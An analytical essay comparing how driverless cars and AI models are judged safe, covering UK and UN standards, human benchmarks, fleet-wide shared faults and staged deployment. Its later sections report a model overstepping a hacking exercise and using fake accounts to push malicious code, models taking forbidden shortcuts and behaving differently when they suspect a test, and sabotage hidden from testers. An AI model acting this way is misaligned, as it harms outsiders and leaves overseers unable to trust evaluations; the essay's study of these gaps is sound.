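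In June 2026, the Department for Transport published its draft principles for consultation in *Automated vehicles* (2026). The draft makes the careful and competent driver the minimum standard. Its ten principles are mostly about behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, obeying traffic laws and staying within the limits of the car's design. Some respondents to earlier consultations wanted a higher standard, but the department replied that nobody had defined one and that setting one could delay the safety benefits.

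The department also rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Small trials would not include enough driving to prove that a car met such a target, crash rates differ between types of road, and some police forces' records are unreliable. The results would also arrive too late to help decide whether to allow the car.

These are good reasons, but the alternative resembles a driving test. The department assumes that if a car behaves like a careful and competent driver, such cars will collectively be as safe as those drivers. Records of earlier drivers support that assumption for people, but a new machine could behave well in every test and still have a rare, deadly fault.

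The Act partly makes up for this by requiring the transport secretary to report each year on how the cars perform. In practice, Britain would therefore judge the cars' competence before letting them operate and their reliability mostly afterwards.

The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. ITS UK, a transport-technology industry group, supported the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). The government does not appear to have published a final version by early December.

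The United Nations rules use almost the same words, requiring a self-driving system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that manufacturers must show this with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, rather than by passing fixed tests.

A UN forum adopted the rules on 24 June 2026, and UN News's *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that they were expected to take effect in about a month. But a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object to the main regulation. The regulation will fail only if more than a fifth of them object. It was therefore still pending in early December 2026 and can't take effect before the end of January 2027.

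The UN rules also don't settle how to measure a competent and careful driver. In May 2026, Britain proposed guidance that would let manufacturers compare a car either with a model of a human driver or with a list of good driving behaviours (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026)). A related proposal states that no single approach is better than the others. Two manufacturers could therefore meet the same legal standard with different measures.

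### Which human driver to compare with

The average driver is the easiest benchmark to measure, because police count crashes and surveys estimate miles driven. But that average includes novices and people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone.

Suppose sober, attentive and experienced drivers cover 90% of all miles, and everyone else crashes six times as often per mile. The average crash rate is then 1.5 times the first group's rate. A machine that crashes 20% less than average would therefore crash 20% more than the first group. Its maker could truthfully call it safer than human drivers, but a driver from the first group who switched to it would be more likely to crash.

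The choice matters less when the gap is large. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would still be a 73% reduction against the sober, experienced drivers in this example.

Sober, experienced drivers come close to the legal standard, but their crash rate is difficult to measure. Police can record that a driver in a crash was drunk, but nobody records how many miles sober people drive without crashing. Researchers can remove drunk drivers from the crash count, but they then have to estimate how many miles to remove as well. This is a practical problem under the draft British principles, which require comparisons to represent drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding.

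Waymo compares its software with a computer model of a driver who is never impaired and always watching the danger, a method that doesn't require counting miles. It simulates real crashes and calculates whether the modeled driver could have braked or steered away in time. In a 2022 study, Waymo simulated 16 fatal crashes in Arizona, replacing the driver who had not started the conflict with either the model or its own software. It reported that the model would have avoided 10 of the crashes and the software 12.

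A margin of two crashes is slim evidence that the software is better, and both results depend on the simulation. The model is still a demanding benchmark, since no real person is always attentive. But it tests only how a driver reacts once danger has appeared, while much of a good driver's skill lies in slowing down early enough that the danger never develops.

| Human benchmark | Main advantage | Main weakness |
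|---|---|---|
| Average driver | shows the effect of replacing a typical mile of driving | includes novices and drunk drivers |
| Sober, experienced driver | closest to the legal standard | nobody counts these drivers' miles separately |
| Always-attentive model | works on a single crash and sets a high standard | covers reactions more than caution, and no such driver exists |

### New drivers every year, and copies that share faults

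Comparing crash rates at one moment also misses how the two populations change. Every year brings new human novices who have to learn the same lessons, however safe older drivers have become. In New Jersey, about 100,000 people a year got their first licence between the ages of 17 and 20. Over their first two years, they averaged about 0.11 more crashes each than they would have had at their month-24 rate throughout, or roughly 11,000 extra crashes for each year's new drivers.

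Every new car can start service with what the rest of the fleet has learned. This is a large advantage, but it may not last if the company replaces the software. The Princeton University researchers found that reliability did not always improve from one generation of AI models to the next. A developer who replaces a model may lose some of the old model's good behaviour, even with the same data.

Copies of the same software also share its faults, so they can fail together. Suppose each of 10,000 cars has a one in 10,000 chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, the fleet averages one a day, and ten or more on the same day would happen about once in 25,000 years. If all the cars instead fail together on one day in 10,000, or about once every 27 years, the average is still one a day. The harm is far worse, though, because hospitals and roads could cope with about one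 failure a day but not with 10,000 at once.

Shared faults are also harder to rule out by testing. A year without a failure gives this fleet 3.65 million failure-free car-days. If failures are independent, that is enough to show a failure rate below one in 1.2 million car-days. But a shared fault had only 365 days on which to appear, so the same record can't rule out one that occurs every four months.

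In a mild example from December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and many Waymo cars stopped at dark junctions at the same time. Waymo said that the cars usually handled such junctions but sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation, and that the surge in requests created a backlog. The whole fleet shared the human help that made each car more reliable.

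AI agents can also spread errors to one another. The Princeton researchers warn that when one agent uses another's output, everything that follows can build on a single mistake. Having different models check each other should help, but only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

### Staged deployment and who bears the risk

Companies can limit the damage from undiscovered faults by introducing a system in stages, much as graduated licensing keeps new drivers out of the hardest conditions. According to *Driverless cars are a progressive cause* (O'Malley, 2026), Waymo, Wayve and Baidu were testing driverless taxis in London in October 2026, and Wayve had begun carrying passengers with a safety driver the month before.

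The rule of three gives a rough guide to how fast a fleet can grow. After n trips without a serious failure, the next n should bring no more than about three such failures, if the software and conditions stay the same and failures are independent. A company that doubles its total mileage at each stage can keep the likely harm of each stage small. The estimate no longer holds after a major update or a move to a new city, because the software or conditions have changed. Crashes among New Jersey's young drivers similarly rose when they moved from intermediate to full licences.

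The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* recommends a similar approach for AI models. It treats tests before release as necessary, but recommends that control depend mainly on staged deployment, live data, incident handling and repeated authorisation. This approach works best for failures that are small and visible at first. It gives little protection against irreversible harm, such as the release of instructions for a weapon.

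Staged deployment also puts people at risk who never agreed to take part. *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes an author of a book on driverless cars who argues that regulators would surely have halted a drug trial with as many deaths as road testing has caused. Commenters on the post replied that trials stop when patients on the drug do worse than the others, not whenever somebody dies. That is the right way to judge whether the cars save lives overall. But unlike patients in a trial, a cyclist next to a driverless car has usually had no chance to consent.

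The cyclist also hasn't agreed to share the road with a 17-year-old in their first month of driving. Societies accept that risk because nearly everyone was once a novice, and because people can't become reliable drivers without driving. A company has more alternatives, including simulation and safety drivers, so the public can reasonably expect it to use them before exposing people to the risk.

Local control over that exposure is limited. The London Assembly Transport Committee notes that the national government decides whether companies can test on London's roads, and the city's transport authority has no say. However, a driverless passenger service needs the authority's consent.

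A safety test can put outsiders at risk. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs of an AISI hacking exercise, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, which was its normal practice at the time and which it has since stopped.

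### Failures that depend on being tested

Failure rates from tests predict failures in use only if a system behaves the same way in both. A language model may notice signs of a test and behave differently. AISI found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

If that share applied to 1,000 tests without a failure, only 40 would be free of any written suspicion that the model was being tested. The rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 0.3% for all 1,000 tests but about 7% for those 40. Even the 7% bound is doubtful, because the 40 may be unusual in other ways, and a model can detect a test without writing that down.

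A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting any differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes being aware of a test from behaving consistently whether or not there is one. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judged that awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its automated audits, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema points out that Anthropic says little about whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

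Results differ in direction across the available experiments. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a tentative test in which Claude Fable 5.2 took forbidden shortcuts in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a line in the prompt said that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line barely changed the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1, which fell from 57% to 53%.

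*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports the opposite kind of gap at OpenAI, in how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test supposedly measured moved its success rate substantially, in one direction when the stated objective was correct and in the other when it was incorrect.

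These results may be compatible, because the line that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour identified the test as a benchmark and also described what it measured. If that explains the difference, a model's guess about what the testers want affects its behaviour more than its suspicion that it is being tested, and a test could make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

An improvement between models is hard to explain for the same reason. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI agree newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in follow-up tests of the hacking incident, but disagree about whether the cause was better training or awareness of being tested.

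People also behave differently when someone is watching. Teenagers had far fewer crashes and near-crashes with a parent in the car than in their first months of driving alone. Their supervised record would have been a poor predictor of how often they crashed alone, which only records of solo driving showed.

Developers can similarly watch models in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and deployment, and with audits that look for bad behaviour. But monitoring works only if developers can see what an agent is doing and why. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's post, that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

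A reliability figure from tests is still useful evidence about ordinary mistakes. An agent is unlikely to misread a date or refund the wrong amount only when it thinks nobody is looking, so a large number of varied tests can estimate how often it makes such mistakes. Failures in tests also show that the system is capable of them under at least some conditions.

The figure is much weaker evidence about behaviour that a model might hide. A model that would sabotage its work only when confident it was not being tested could pass a million tests without a failure. Another million tests would narrow the statistical bound but provide no evidence against such sabotage. Records from real use help more, but the situations that worry people most, such as a chance to disable oversight undetected, may be too rare to appear in them.
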